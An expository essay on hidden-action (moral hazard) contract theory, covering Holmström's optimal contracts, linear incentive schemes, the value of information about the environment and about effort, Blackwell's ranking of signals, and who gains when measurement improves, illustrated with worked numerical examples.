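# Who benefits from knowing more when effort is hidden: information asymmetry in incentive contracts with learning parties

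## The hidden-action problem and what each party can know

The hidden-action problem, also called moral hazard, arises when one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. It can occur between an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a homeowner and a builder, or an insurer and a policyholder who might not lock the door. One party, the principal, offers a contract and receives the outcome. The other, the agent, accepts the contract and decides how hard to work. The principal can base payment only on what she observes, and because the outcome depends on luck as well as effort, a bad result does not prove that the agent shirked.

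Hidden effort is seldom the only information gap between principal and agent. A salesman may know his territory better than the head office that sets his commission, while a chain with thousands of shops may know local demand better than a new franchisee. Either side may also spend money to find out more. What the better-informed party knows, and when, determines whether the advantage raises or lowers the agent's effort and which party benefits.

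### Who moves when

*Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups* (Leitner and Wall, 2019) describes the standard model in five steps. The principal offers a contract. The agent accepts or refuses it. If he accepts, he chooses an effort a, which he cannot revise. Then the environment θ takes its value. It includes anything outside the agent's control that affects the result, such as the weather or the state of the market. Finally, effort and environment together produce an outcome x, which both parties see, and the agent receives the payment s(x) set by the contract.

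If the principal is indifferent to risk, her utility is what remains after she pays the agent, x − s(x). The agent's utility is the value he puts on his pay minus the disutility of his effort. He usually dislikes risk, so a payment that varies with the outcome is worth less to him than a fixed payment equal to its average.

Two conditions limit the contracts the principal can offer. The participation constraint requires the contract to give the agent at least the utility he could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires the effort she wants to be the effort he prefers once he has signed. If she could observe effort, she could prescribe it, and only the participation constraint would matter. The best result in that case is called the first best, and the best result when both constraints apply is called the second best.

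Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which the principal reaches the first best without seeing effort. If there is no uncertainty, the outcome reveals the effort. If some outcomes are impossible unless the agent has shirked, the principal can threaten a severe penalty for those outcomes and pay a flat wage otherwise. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can in effect rent him the whole project for a fixed fee, and he then works for himself. Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded that monitoring a risk-neutral agent therefore gains nothing. Hidden effort causes a problem only when outcomes are noisy and the agent is risk-averse, or when there is a limit on what the agent can pay.

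### Holmström's program

Most later work starts from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, who wrote the principal's task as a constrained optimisation. She chooses a payment rule s and an effort a to

maximise E[G(x − s(x))]

subject to E[U(s(x)) − V(a)] ≥ H̄,

and a maximises E[U(s(x)) − V(a′)] over all feasible efforts a′.

Here G is the principal's utility from money, U the agent's utility from money, V his disutility of effort and H̄ the utility he could get elsewhere. The principal cannot choose the agent's effort directly, so she picks the effort she wants and looks for the cheapest payment rule that would lead him to choose it.

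Following James Mirrlees, Holmström treated effort as a choice among probability distributions over outcomes. Let f(x, a) be the probability density of outcome x under effort a, and f_a the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The best payment rule then satisfies

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a).

The left side compares what one more unit of money is worth to the principal and to the agent. If sharing risk were the only concern, this ratio would be the same for every outcome, which with a risk-neutral principal means a flat wage. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, high enough for the agent to accept. The last term makes pay depart from the flat wage. The ratio f_a/f is positive for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Holmström proved that μ, the weight of the incentive constraint, is positive,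 so the principal would still like more effort than she gets. The agent therefore earns more than under pure risk sharing after outcomes that are evidence of effort, and less after those that are evidence against it.

Holmström read the ratio f_a/f in two ways. First, it compares benefit with cost, since the size of f_a measures how much incentive a bonus or penalty at x provides, and f measures how often the parties bear the badly shared risk that comes with it. Second, it is the slope of the log-likelihood, which a statistician would use to estimate an unknown effort from the observed outcome. He conceded that this second reading is odd, because the principal in the model can work out which effort her contract induces and has nothing left to infer. She still pays as if she were inferring it, which is why further evidence about effort is worth putting into the contract.

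Holmström's example is a machine repairman. The machine runs for a random, exponentially distributed time x whose average equals the repairman's effort a. He gets utility 2√w from pay w, and effort reduces his utility by a². Holmström measures joint welfare with a weight λ on the agent's utility. With λ set at one half, the first best is an effort of 1 and a flat payment of 1/4. When the principal cannot see effort, her best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)², which starts at 1/16 for a machine that fails at once and rises at an increasing rate the longer it runs. Effort falls to 1/2, and joint welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

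### The linear benchmark

The repairman's contract is nonlinear, and small changes in the probabilities would change its shape. A simpler version of the model has a one-line solution. The outcome is x = a + θ, where a is the agent's effort and θ is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the agent a²/2, and he has constant risk aversion r. His pay is αx + β, where α is his share of the outcome and β is a fixed amount.

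Restricting pay to a linear function of the outcome needs a defence, because with normal shocks the unrestricted problem has a strange solution. Mirrlees showed that the principal can come as close as she likes to the first best with a flat wage and a severe penalty for extremely bad outcomes. An outcome far out in the lower tail is overwhelming evidence of shirking, so the penalty deters shirking but hardly ever falls on an agent who works. Nobody writes such contracts, and Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, attributed the problem to the model giving the agent too few options. A real salesperson watches the month's total build up and, on reaching the target, may push the next sale into the following month. A constant commission rate removes any gain from such timing. When they let the agent adjust his effort over time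 and assumed constant risk aversion, the best contract was linear.

To solve the linear case, express the agent's utility as a certainty equivalent, the sure sum he would value as highly as his risky pay net of effort:

αa + β − a²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

The last term is the cost of the risk he carries. He raises effort until one more unit costs him what it earns him, which happens at a = α. The principal expects (1 − α)a − β. Adding the two and putting in a = α gives a total surplus of α − α²/2 − rσ²α²/2. This is largest at

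α* = 1/(1 + rσ²), where total surplus = 1/(2(1 + rσ²)) = α*/2.

The fixed payment β drops out because it divides the surplus without changing its size. In the first best, the agent would choose an effort of 1 for a fixed wage and the surplus would be 1/2, so the optimal share is also the fraction of the first-best surplus that the two parties realise. With rσ² = 1, for example, the agent receives half the outcome and supplies an effort of 1/2. The outcome averages 1/2, from which effort takes 1/8 and risk another 1/8, leaving a surplus of 1/4. If rσ² falls to 1/4, the share rises to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4.

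### What the standard model tells each party

All of these calculations assume that the principal knows r, σ² and the agent's cost of effort. Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, itemise who knows what in Holmström's model:

| Item | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The effort | no | yes |
| The realised environment, before signing | no | no |
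| The realised environment, before choosing effort | no | no |
| The realised environment, afterwards | no | yes |
| The distribution of the environment | yes | yes |
| The feasible actions | yes | yes |
| The agent's costs, attitude to risk and outside option | yes | yes |
| How effort and environment combine | yes | yes |
| The outcome | yes | yes |

The agent can work out θ afterwards by subtracting his effort from the outcome. The principal sees only the outcome, so she can't separate effort from θ. If she learned θ after the fact, she could recover the effort by the same subtraction, so the action stays hidden partly because she doesn't observe the realised environment.

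It matters when the agent learns θ. If he knows it before signing, he can refuse a contract that is worth refusing only in a bad environment, and the principal has to design her offer with that in mind. If he learns it after signing but before working, he can fit his effort to conditions. Holmström briefly covered this second case in 1979, with an agent who sees a signal about θ and then chooses his effort. The optimality condition keeps its form, except that the pay for each outcome now reflects an average of the incentive effects across all the signals the agent might have seen. Under some signals, the principal may prefer that he work less.

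Other authors relax the model's assumptions about what both parties know. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, point out that the optimal contract depends on exact probabilities and costs, and that small errors in them can change it. They also describe Gabriel Carroll's result that a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions should offer a linear contract if she wants the best guarantee against any other actions he might be able to take. This justification for linear contracts is separate from Holmström and Milgrom's. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and agent have different models of how the environment changes from one state to the next, and the principal has to infer the agent's model before she can design a suitable contract.

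The accounting theorists Joel Demski and Gerald Feltham distinguished two uses of information that the table combines. Decision-facilitating information improves a party's choice by reducing uncertainty beforehand. Decision-influencing information is used to control someone else's choice, usually because pay depends on the information. Rainfall data can serve both purposes. In spring, a forecast helps a tenant farmer decide how much work to put into a field, and after the harvest, rain gauge readings let the landlord judge whether the weather or the tenant caused a poor crop. The 1979 model is almost entirely about the landlord's use. Leitner and Wall (2019) argue that it assumes away most decision-facilitating problems, since both sides start with all the information they need except the effort and the realised shock.

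### Three kinds of learner

A party who doesn't initially know the distribution of θ, or which effort yields the highest payoff, has to learn it. The party's speed of learning and its vulnerability while learning depend on the method it uses.

The simplest learner remembers the last m periods and predicts the next θ as the mean of the values he observed or estimated in them. If the shocks are independent and he observed them correctly, the variance of his prediction around the true mean is σ²/m. Working longer does not reduce it, because each new observation replaces an old one. *An Agent-Based Model of Delegation Relationships With Hidden-Action* (Reinwald and Wall, 2020) uses limited memory to relax what it calls the "heroic" assumptions of the standard model, and most of the simulation work on the problem does the same.

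A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule, weighting each observation according to its precision. Suppose his prior belief about the mean of θ is centered at about zero, with variance σ², and he then observes one shock of 2. He moves his estimate to 1, whereas an averager who remembers only one period would move to 2. After nine observations, he puts nine tenths of the weight on the data. Unlike an averager, he also knows how uncertain he still is, so he can work out what one more observation would be worth and compare that with its price.

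A no-regret learner can choose actions based on their past payoffs, without holding any beliefs about the environment. His regret after T rounds is the total that the best single action would have earned him, minus what he actually earned. An algorithm is no-regret if this gap divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to someone in a new job who cannot tell how much effort the boss expects. They concentrate on mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose accumulated payoff is well below that of the best action so far. Such a learner may have full feedback, seeing what every action would have paid, or bandit feedback, seeing only the payoff of the action he took. In either case, the regret calculation takes the principal's past contracts as given and does not account for what she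 would have offered had he behaved differently.

A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. A worker might find that no single level of effort would have beaten his overall record, but that he would have done better by working moderately on every day he worked hard. In the long run, a no-swap-regret learner misses no gains of this kind. Principals can learn too, and Dütting and colleagues measure a principal's regret against the best single contract she could have offered throughout.

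### Why one number is not enough

An information advantage can affect effort, the principal's utility, the agent's utility and total surplus differently, so neither total surplus nor the agent's effort is enough to judge the advantage by.

More effort is not always better. In the linear benchmark, any effort above 1 costs more than it yields, and Leitner and Wall found in their 2021 simulations that agents with limited information sometimes work harder than the optimum. The principal's profit also doesn't show how well the agent does. In an example by Guruganesh and colleagues, a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the agent spends 0, 1/6 or 1/2 on effort. With a share of 1/3, the agent chooses the middle action, and with a share of 2/3, the highest. The principal's expected profit is 1/3 in both cases, but the agent's expected utility rises from 0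 to 1/6.

The two utilities can also move in opposite directions. Dütting and colleagues consider outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, with an agent who can idle, work moderately at a cost of 1 or work hard at a cost of 2. If the principal pays him 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes, he works moderately, and her expected utility is 2 while his is 1. If she cancels the payment for the middle outcome, hard work becomes as attractive to him as moderate work. If he then works hard, her expected utility rises to 3.5 and his falls to 0.5, even though the total rises from 3 to 4.

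That agent still earns a rent, meaning more than his outside option, because payments in the example can never be negative (limited liability). Limits on what the agent can pay the principal can determine who gains from the same improvement. Take the linear benchmark with an outside option worth zero and a principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and let rσ² fall from 1 to 1/4 because the shocks have become smaller. If she can charge a fixed fee, effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and she takes all of it by charging the agent 0.24 up front. If the contract can contain only a share α, her expected income is (1 − α)α, which is highest at α = 1/2 whatever the variance. She therefore leaves the share unchanged, effort stays at 0.5, and her income stays at 0.25. The whole benefit, about 0.09, goes to the agent, who now carries less risk. The contracts in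 Leitner and Wall's simulations pay only a share.

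## Why gathering information about the environment pays, and on what conditions

The case for gathering information is simplest for someone who acts alone. Suppose a farmer can consult a free forecast before deciding whether to irrigate. She could still do whatever she would have done without it, so the forecast cannot lower her expected utility. If some possible forecast would change her decision, consulting it raises her expected utility, because she would switch only if she expected to do better. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, traces this argument to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and I. J. Good. In Savage's version, "the person is free to ignore the observation."

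Let u(a, θ) be her utility from action a in environment θ, and let s be the signal. Then

max over a of E[u(a, θ)] ≤ E[max over a of E[u(a, θ) | s]].

On the left she picks one action using only her prior beliefs. On the right she picks again after each signal, and she can always match the left side by choosing that same action every time. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the signal. Hirshleifer (1971) states this condition in *The Private and Social Value of Information*: "Information is of value only if it can affect action."

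Wheeler points out that the proof assumes the decision-maker will maximise expected utility when she chooses, keep the same preferences until then, and update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. A learner who averages the last few periods does not meet the last condition. If he already had a good idea of the average season and then plans around one freak year, he would have done better not to look. Wheeler also thinks the argument can fail for a lone decision-maker who is otherwise careful but holds a range of probabilities for an event, because an observation can widen the range.

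### Ranking signals

The argument compares a signal with no signal. To compare two signals, economists use a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). An experiment, in his sense, gives the probability of each signal in each state of the environment. A second experiment is a garbling of the first if adding random noise to the first one's signals reproduces it. The noise may depend on the signal but not on the state itself. If E is the original experiment's table of probabilities, *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) writes the garbled version as GE, where G is a matrix with no negative entries whose columns each sum to 1.

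Suppose a forecast of a wet or dry summer is right 90% of the time in both kinds of summer. A careless assistant then swaps "wet" and "dry" in a random quarter of the reports. The forecast that reaches the farmer is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three equivalent statements of what it means for one experiment to be at least as informative as another:

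- The less informative experiment is a garbling of the more informative one.
- Any strategy that is possible with the less informative experiment is also possible with the more informative one.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker weakly prefers the more informative experiment, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

A garbled signal cannot be better than the original, because someone with the 90% forecast could scramble it herself by tossing coins and so do anything the holder of the 70% forecast can do. The harder half of the theorem is that if neither experiment is a garbling of the other, some decision-makers will prefer the first and others the second. This is the usual situation. For example, one forecaster may never miss a wet summer but raise many false alarms, while another never raises a false alarm but misses half the wet summers. A farmer whom a flood would ruin may want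 the first forecaster, and one who finds precautions expensive may want the second.

### A principal who can commit

A principal who sees a signal about the environment before making her offer can ignore it and offer the contract she would have offered without it. Ignoring the signal leaves her no worse off only if the agent responds to that contract as he would have if she had not seen it. He will if he already knows what she has found out, because he then learns nothing new about the environment from her offer.

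In *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2025) prove that a signal about the state cannot raise the principal's expected cost on average. Their principal commits to a rule for how she will react to each of the agent's actions. The agent, who knows the state, then acts, and she carries out the rule. For any given rule and response, her expected cost is an average over the states, weighted by her beliefs, so it plots as a straight line against the probability she gives one state. She picks the rule with the lowest expected cost at her current belief, so her cost follows the lowest of these lines, which form a concave curve. A signal replaces her belief with one of several new beliefs that average out to the old one. Because the curve is concave, the average cost at the new beliefs is at most the cost at the old belief. The proof works because the agent's response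 depends on the state and the rule, not on the principal's beliefs.

The agent can lose or gain when the principal learns the state. In one of their examples, the principal's expected cost falls from 2.6 to 1 and the agent's rises from 2.6 to 3. In another, hers falls from 2 to 1 and his falls from 2 to 1.75, so he would willingly tell her the state.

### An example with an unknown task cost

A task costs the agent either 1 or 3, with equal chance, and only he knows which. The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agent accepts if it at least covers his cost. The task succeeds if he does it and fails otherwise, so success reveals effort and the principal can pay for success. Hidden effort therefore poses no difficulty here, and the principal's only problem is that she doesn't know the environment, which in this case is the cost of the task.

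Suppose success is worth 4 to the principal. If she offers 1, the agent accepts half the time, and she earns 3 × ½ = 1.5 on average. If she offers 3, he always accepts, but she earns only 1. So if she doesn't know his cost, she offers 1. If she does know it, she offers exactly that amount and earns 3 or 1, which averages 2. The agent then always works, but he earns no rent with or without her information, because he is paid only his cost.

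Suppose success is worth 6 to the principal, and the task costs the agent 1 or 3 with equal probability. If she doesn't know the cost, she earns 2.5 on average by offering 1, because he works only when the cost is 1, and 3 by offering 3, because he always works. She therefore offers 3, and his rent averages 1 because he keeps 2 half the time. If she learns the cost before making the offer, she pays him just that and earns 5 or 3, which averages 4. The task gets done as often as before, so her gain of 1 comes entirely from the rent he loses.

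An imperfect report of the cost has more complicated effects. Whether the report is right 70% or 90% of the time, her best policy is to offer 1 after a report of "low cost" and 3 after "high cost".

| Success is worth | Her report of the cost | Chance the task gets done | Principal earns | Agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 70% right | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
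| 4 | 90% right | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| 4 | perfect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | none | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 70% right | 0.85 | 3.25 | 0.30 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 90% right | 0.95 | 3.75 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| 6 | perfect | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The principal earns more with each improvement in the report, as Blackwell's theorem implies, but the other columns can rise or fall. When success is worth 4, the agent gains more from the 70% report than the principal does, because she sometimes offers 3 for a task that costs him 1. When success is worth 6, the same report reduces effort, because in 15% of cases she offers 1 for a task that costs him 3, and he refuses. She still gains 0.25, but he loses 0.70, so the total falls.

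### What information is worth

The value of information is the difference between what a party can expect with it and without it. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, picture a poker player who could pay someone to hold up a mirror behind his opponent. The value of the mirror is the most he should pay for it. If the principal cares only about her expected income, the rule is to buy a signal when

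V = E[best expected income after the signal] − best expected income without it

is greater than its price. If several signals are on offer, she should take the one with the largest gap between value and price.

In the example, perfect knowledge of the cost is worth 0.5 to her when success is worth 4, and 1 when it is worth 6. If success is worth less than 3, the information is worth nothing, because she would never pay for the expensive task and offers at most 1 either way. The value of the information rises steadily as the value of success goes from 3 to 5, then stays at 1.

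The value of a signal also rises unevenly with its accuracy. When success is worth 6, a report that is right 60% of the time or less is worthless to the principal, because she would offer 3 whatever the result. Above 60%, each further percentage point is worth 0.025. A principal who tested whether information pays by trying a cheap, inaccurate report would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Perfect information may also be too expensive. Velicheti and colleagues model a signal whose price rises with its precision, and they find cases in which the principal does best with a noisy one. If she can learn only by trying out contracts, the price of information is the income she gives up during the trials.

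Her willingness to pay is a poor guide to the information's value to both parties together. Suppose success is worth 6 and a perfect report costs 0.8. She buys the report, which leaves her 0.2 better off and the agent 1 worse off without producing any extra effort. Hirshleifer found the same gap between private and joint value in markets. His traders hold claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two possible states. A trader who secretly learns which state is coming can sell the claims that won't pay out at the old price, and in Hirshleifer's numerical example this raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices adjust, the identical traders consume what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Public information did have social value in his model once people could use it to change what they produced. Similarly, in the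 task example, learning the cost increases the combined payoff if it gets more work done, and otherwise only moves money between the parties.

### When the other party reacts

Hirshleifer also showed that free information can leave everybody worse off. His risk-averse traders want to insure one another against the bad state. If someone announces the state before they trade, they can no longer insure, and those who hold the wrong claims bear the whole loss. He wrote that such a community would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until trading was over. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) studied an outsider of this kind, whom they called a maven. He does not play the game, but he can change its equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. They derive a formula for what his information is worth.

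A player can also lose by being the only one who is informed. Wheeler retells an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne with two equally likely states. A woman can choose a safe action or one of two gambles, each of which wins in one state and loses in the other. When neither player knows the state, she plays safe, her opponent cooperates, and each gets 2. If she learns the state and her opponent knows that she has, he can predict that she will take the winning gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he kept cooperating. He therefore switches to an action that guarantees him 1, and her payoff drops to at most 1.5, so she would refuse the information even if it were free.

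The principal could ignore the state, but that would help her only if the agent believed she would, so her ability to commit matters. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player who can cheaply buy information about the other's move earns less, because the other retreats to a safe strategy. The first player would prefer to be able to promise not to look. People seem to understand the value of such a promise. In the laboratory experiments of *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, pairs of participants saw two possible games. Each chose whether to find out, for free, which one they were about to play, and the other player learned of this choice before play began. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could make their counterpart more cooperative.

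Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, found examples of almost every combination of effects. Information can help all the players, only the player who receives it, or only the player who does not, and it can hurt both. But in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Dreef and Borm prove that a player is never made worse off by learning the outcome of an opening chance move, even if the opponent knows it too. A contract is not a zero-sum game, however, because effort can make both parties better off.

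Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. In Osborne's case, the opponent also learns that the player is informed. Neyman put both situations inside one larger game, refined only one player's information, and showed that this player cannot then be worse off in equilibrium. On his account, the harm comes from the opponent's knowledge of the player's advantage. A principal who studies the environment in secret is therefore safer than one whose agent sees her doing it. For instance, if the agent expects her to discover how easily he can do the work, he may see no point in finding an easier way.

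## Theory: better measurement of effort and who keeps the gain

Besides studying the environment, a principal can pay to measure the agent's effort, for example by hiring a supervisor, sending an inspector or keeping better accounts. If the parties agree in advance how pay will depend on the findings, the information is decision-influencing, meaning that it is intended to change the agent's choice.

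### The informativeness principle

Suppose both parties will see a signal y as well as the outcome x. Holmström proved in 1979 that the best contract uses y exactly when y provides evidence about effort that x does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Steven Shavell independently proved part of it.

Let f(x, y, a) be the joint probability density of outcome and signal under effort a. The signal adds nothing if the density splits into two factors,

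f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y, so the signal adds no information about effort once the outcome is known. If the density does not split this way, the ratio f_a/f, which determines the best pay, can differ between two values of y for the same outcome, and the agent's pay should then differ too.

The proof has two parts. Suppose y is uninformative but the contract uses it anyway. For each outcome, the principal can replace the varying payment with a fixed one that gives the agent the same expected utility. His incentives don't change, and the fixed payment costs her less because he dislikes risk. Now suppose y is informative but the contract ignores it. The principal can raise pay slightly when y is evidence of effort and lower it slightly when y is evidence of shirking. The cost of the added risk grows with the square of the change, while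 the added incentive grows in proportion to it, so a small enough change always benefits the principal. Even a very noisy signal is therefore worth using if it is free.

A signal can be informative without depending on effort, like the rain gauge readings that help a landlord judge a poor harvest. Holmström extended his repairman example similarly by adding a component that the repairman cannot maintain. If someone can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. The difference in pay gives him the same extra utility however long the machine ran.

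The informativeness principle does not show how much a signal is worth, so it is not enough to decide whether to buy one. Holmström pointed out that the principal can reduce the cost by investigating only after bad outcomes or at random. He also warned that an informative signal may be useless if the parties have limited themselves to simple contracts, such as linear ones.

His proof also assumes that the agent's main temptation is to work slightly less. In *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2019), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe a manager who can pursue a sensible project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project. If the pet project is the main temptation, a record of his office hours has no value, because he would spend just as long at the office on either project. They prove that, except in rare borderline cases, a signal is valuable if it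 helps to distinguish the action the principal wants from every alternative. These cases arise when the agent has several temptations and any change in pay that weakens one strengthens another equally.

### Choosing between two measures

The principle applies when comparing a contract that uses a signal with one that leaves it out. A principal who can afford an inspector or a new accounting system, but not both, needs to compare two signals, neither of which contains the other. Holmström believed in 1979 that only Blackwell's comparison, in which the worse signal is a garbling of the better one, could rank such signals in general.

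Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, made the comparison easier by first finding the cheapest way to induce each action and then asking which action is worth its cost. If effort does not change the value the agent puts on money, the first step is a convex programming problem, which standard methods can solve. They showed that garbling a signal never makes an action cheaper to induce, because a principal with the better signal could garble it herself and then save money by replacing the resulting lottery with a sure payment.

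The converse fails, because one signal can be cheaper for every hidden-action problem of this kind even if the other is not a garbling of it. Blackwell's comparison has to hold for decision-makers who may choose among many actions after each signal. A principal chooses only a sum of money, so she has no use for some of the distinctions that would help them. In *Information and Incentives*, Gjesdal (1982) gave a ranking for the hidden-action problem that generalises Blackwell's. He also found that Blackwell's ranking can fail if effort changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent who becomes less risk-averse by working hard may work harder when his pay is random, so adding pure noise to his pay can make both parties better off.

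In *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (1995), Kim ranked signals by how widely they spread the likelihood ratio f_a/f. Suppose a worker passes an effort check 80% of the time and a shirker 40%. The ratio for each result is its probability under work minus its probability under shirking, all divided by its probability under work, which gives 0.5 for a pass and −2 for a fail. If shirkers pass only 20% of the time, the ratios become 0.75 and −3. Both pairs average zero for someone who works, but the second pair lies further from zero, so each result is stronger evidence and the principal can motivate the worker with smaller differences in pay. Kim proved that a signal is better whenever its ratios are a mean-preserving spread of another's, meaning they have the same average but are more dispersed.

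His criterion ranks more pairs of signals than Holmström's or Blackwell's but still leaves many unranked. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that the criterion can seldom compare the information that two auditing policies produce. The paper offers an extension that often can, under an added assumption about the agent's utility from money.

### How the ranking depends on the agent

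Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, asks which signals are better for which kinds of agent. In his example, a project ends either "left" or "right". A worker chooses the probability a that it ends "right", which takes effort that lowers his utility by a². The firm wants him to choose a = 1. At that point, his utility falls at a rate of 2 per unit of probability, so his expected utility from pay must be at least 2 higher when the project ends "right". The firm cannot see how the project ended, so it must base his pay on one of three noisy reports, and it cannot fine him.

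| The report | Expected pay, risk-neutral worker | Expected pay, worker with utility √t from pay t |
|---|---|---|
| A: names the outcome, correct 70% of the time | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| B: blank half the time, otherwise correct 80% of the time | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| C: half the time a strong report, correct 80% of the time; otherwise a weak one, correct 60% of the time | 2.67 | 15.5 |

With a risk-neutral worker, the firm should pay a bonus only for the strongest available evidence that the project ended "right". Under report A, that evidence is 2.33 times as likely if the project ended "right" as if it did not. Under report B, it is four times as likely. The firm has to pay a bonus of 5 with probability 0.7 under A and a bonus of 6.67 with probability 0.4 under B, so B is cheaper, with an average bonus of 2.67 instead of 3.5.

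This ranking reverses if the worker is risk-averse. He gets little extra utility from a large, rare bonus, so the firm must now offer a bonus of 44.4 under B, compared with 25 under A. Report C is cheaper than either, because the firm can spread his pay by giving him 33.7 for strong evidence and 6.7 for weak evidence.

Xia generalises the example into three rankings. The first and least demanding concerns which actions the principal can induce, regardless of cost. The second applies when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal cannot fine him. It depends on how strong the best evidence can be, but not on how often that evidence appears. The third holds whatever the agent's attitude to risk, and it depends on both. It is still less strict than Blackwell's ranking in general, though the two coincide when there are only two possible outcomes. All three require that effort not change the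 agent's attitude to risk, which rules out Gjesdal's exception.

The ranking changes again if the agent's job is to find something out. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), Xia considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay him years before it learns the answer, so it bases his pay on his prediction and on early sales. Xia proves that if enough early data would let the firm tell any two sets of odds apart, it can motivate the consultant to learn anything he is able to learn. This holds however noisy the data are, but the noise can make it extremely expensive.

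Suppose the firm can choose between two sales indicators, with probabilities taken from Xia's example. The first is strong for 70% of successful products and 30% of flops. The second is strong for 50% of successes and 20% of flops. Neither is a garbling of the other. If the firm wanted a risk-neutral manager to make the product succeed and could not fine him, the second would be cheaper, because a strong result is 2.5 times as likely for a success as for a flop, against 2.33 times for the first. For the consultant, the first indicator is always cheaper. He cannot influence whether the product succeeds, so a bonus paid for any success, regardless of his prediction, does not motivate him to investigate. He responds only to the difference in pay between the two predictions, and to create that incentive the firm also needs weak sales to be good evidence of a flop. Xia shows that, for two states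 and two results, the better indicator has the larger gap between the likelihood ratios of its results. The gap is 1.90 for the first indicator and 1.88 for the second.

### When the principal can charge a fee

Holmström called a signal valuable if a contract that used it could make both parties better off. Whether both actually gain depends on their bargaining power and the payments they can make. Suppose, as before, that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent's outside option is worth zero.

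In the linear benchmark, let the agent's risk aversion be r = 2 and the variance of the shock 0.5. The best share to give him is 1/2, and the total surplus is 0.25. Suppose the principal installs a gauge that measures the shock with an independent error of variance 0.5. If she subtracts half the gauge's reading from the outcome before calculating his share, half the shock and half the error remain, with a combined variance of 0.25. The best share and his effort both rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and the surplus grows to 0.33.

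The principal keeps the whole increase. With the original measure, the fixed payment β is zero. With the gauge, his share alone would leave the agent 1/9 better off, so the principal charges him 1/9 for the job. The general reason, given in *Providing Certainty* (2026), is that the principal in the standard model can lower the agent's pay by the same amount at every outcome without changing his incentives, so he earns no rent unless something prevents her from making that cut.

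If the contract can contain only a share, the agent again gets the whole benefit of the smaller variance, so he would pay for the gauge and the principal would not.

### When the agent has limited liability

A different calculation applies when the principal can choose any bonus but can never make the agent pay her. Take the pass/fail check again, with a risk-neutral agent whose effort costs him 1. If a worker passes 80% of the time and a shirker 40%, a bonus w makes effort worthwhile when

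0.8w − 1 ≥ 0.4w.

The smallest bonus that makes the agent work is 2.5. The principal then pays 2 on average, of which 1 compensates the agent for his effort and 1 is rent. If shirkers pass only 20% of the time, the bonus falls to 1.67, the average payment to 1.33 and the rent to 0.33. The agent works as hard as before but receives 0.67 less on average, which the principal keeps.

In general, if a worker passes with probability p, a shirker with probability q, and effort costs c, the rent is

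cq/(p − q).

This is the amount the agent could collect by shirking and hoping to pass, so the principal has to leave him that much to keep him from shirking. Limited liability prevents her from taking the rent back with an entry fee. If he could pay such a fee, both checks would cost her 1 on average and she would gain nothing from the stricter one, which agrees with Harris and Raviv's result that monitoring a risk-neutral agent is worthless.

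An agent with limited liability therefore has reason to resist better measurement. In the example, he would pay up to 0.67 to keep the lenient check, and since the improvement creates no new output, his loss equals the principal's gain. But this assumes that the principal would pay for effort under either check. If his effort is worth only 1.5 to her, inducing it under the lenient check costs more than it is worth, so she offers no bonus. Under the stricter check she does offer one, and the agent's rent rises from 0 to 0.33. An agent who might otherwise lose the job may therefore want better measurement.

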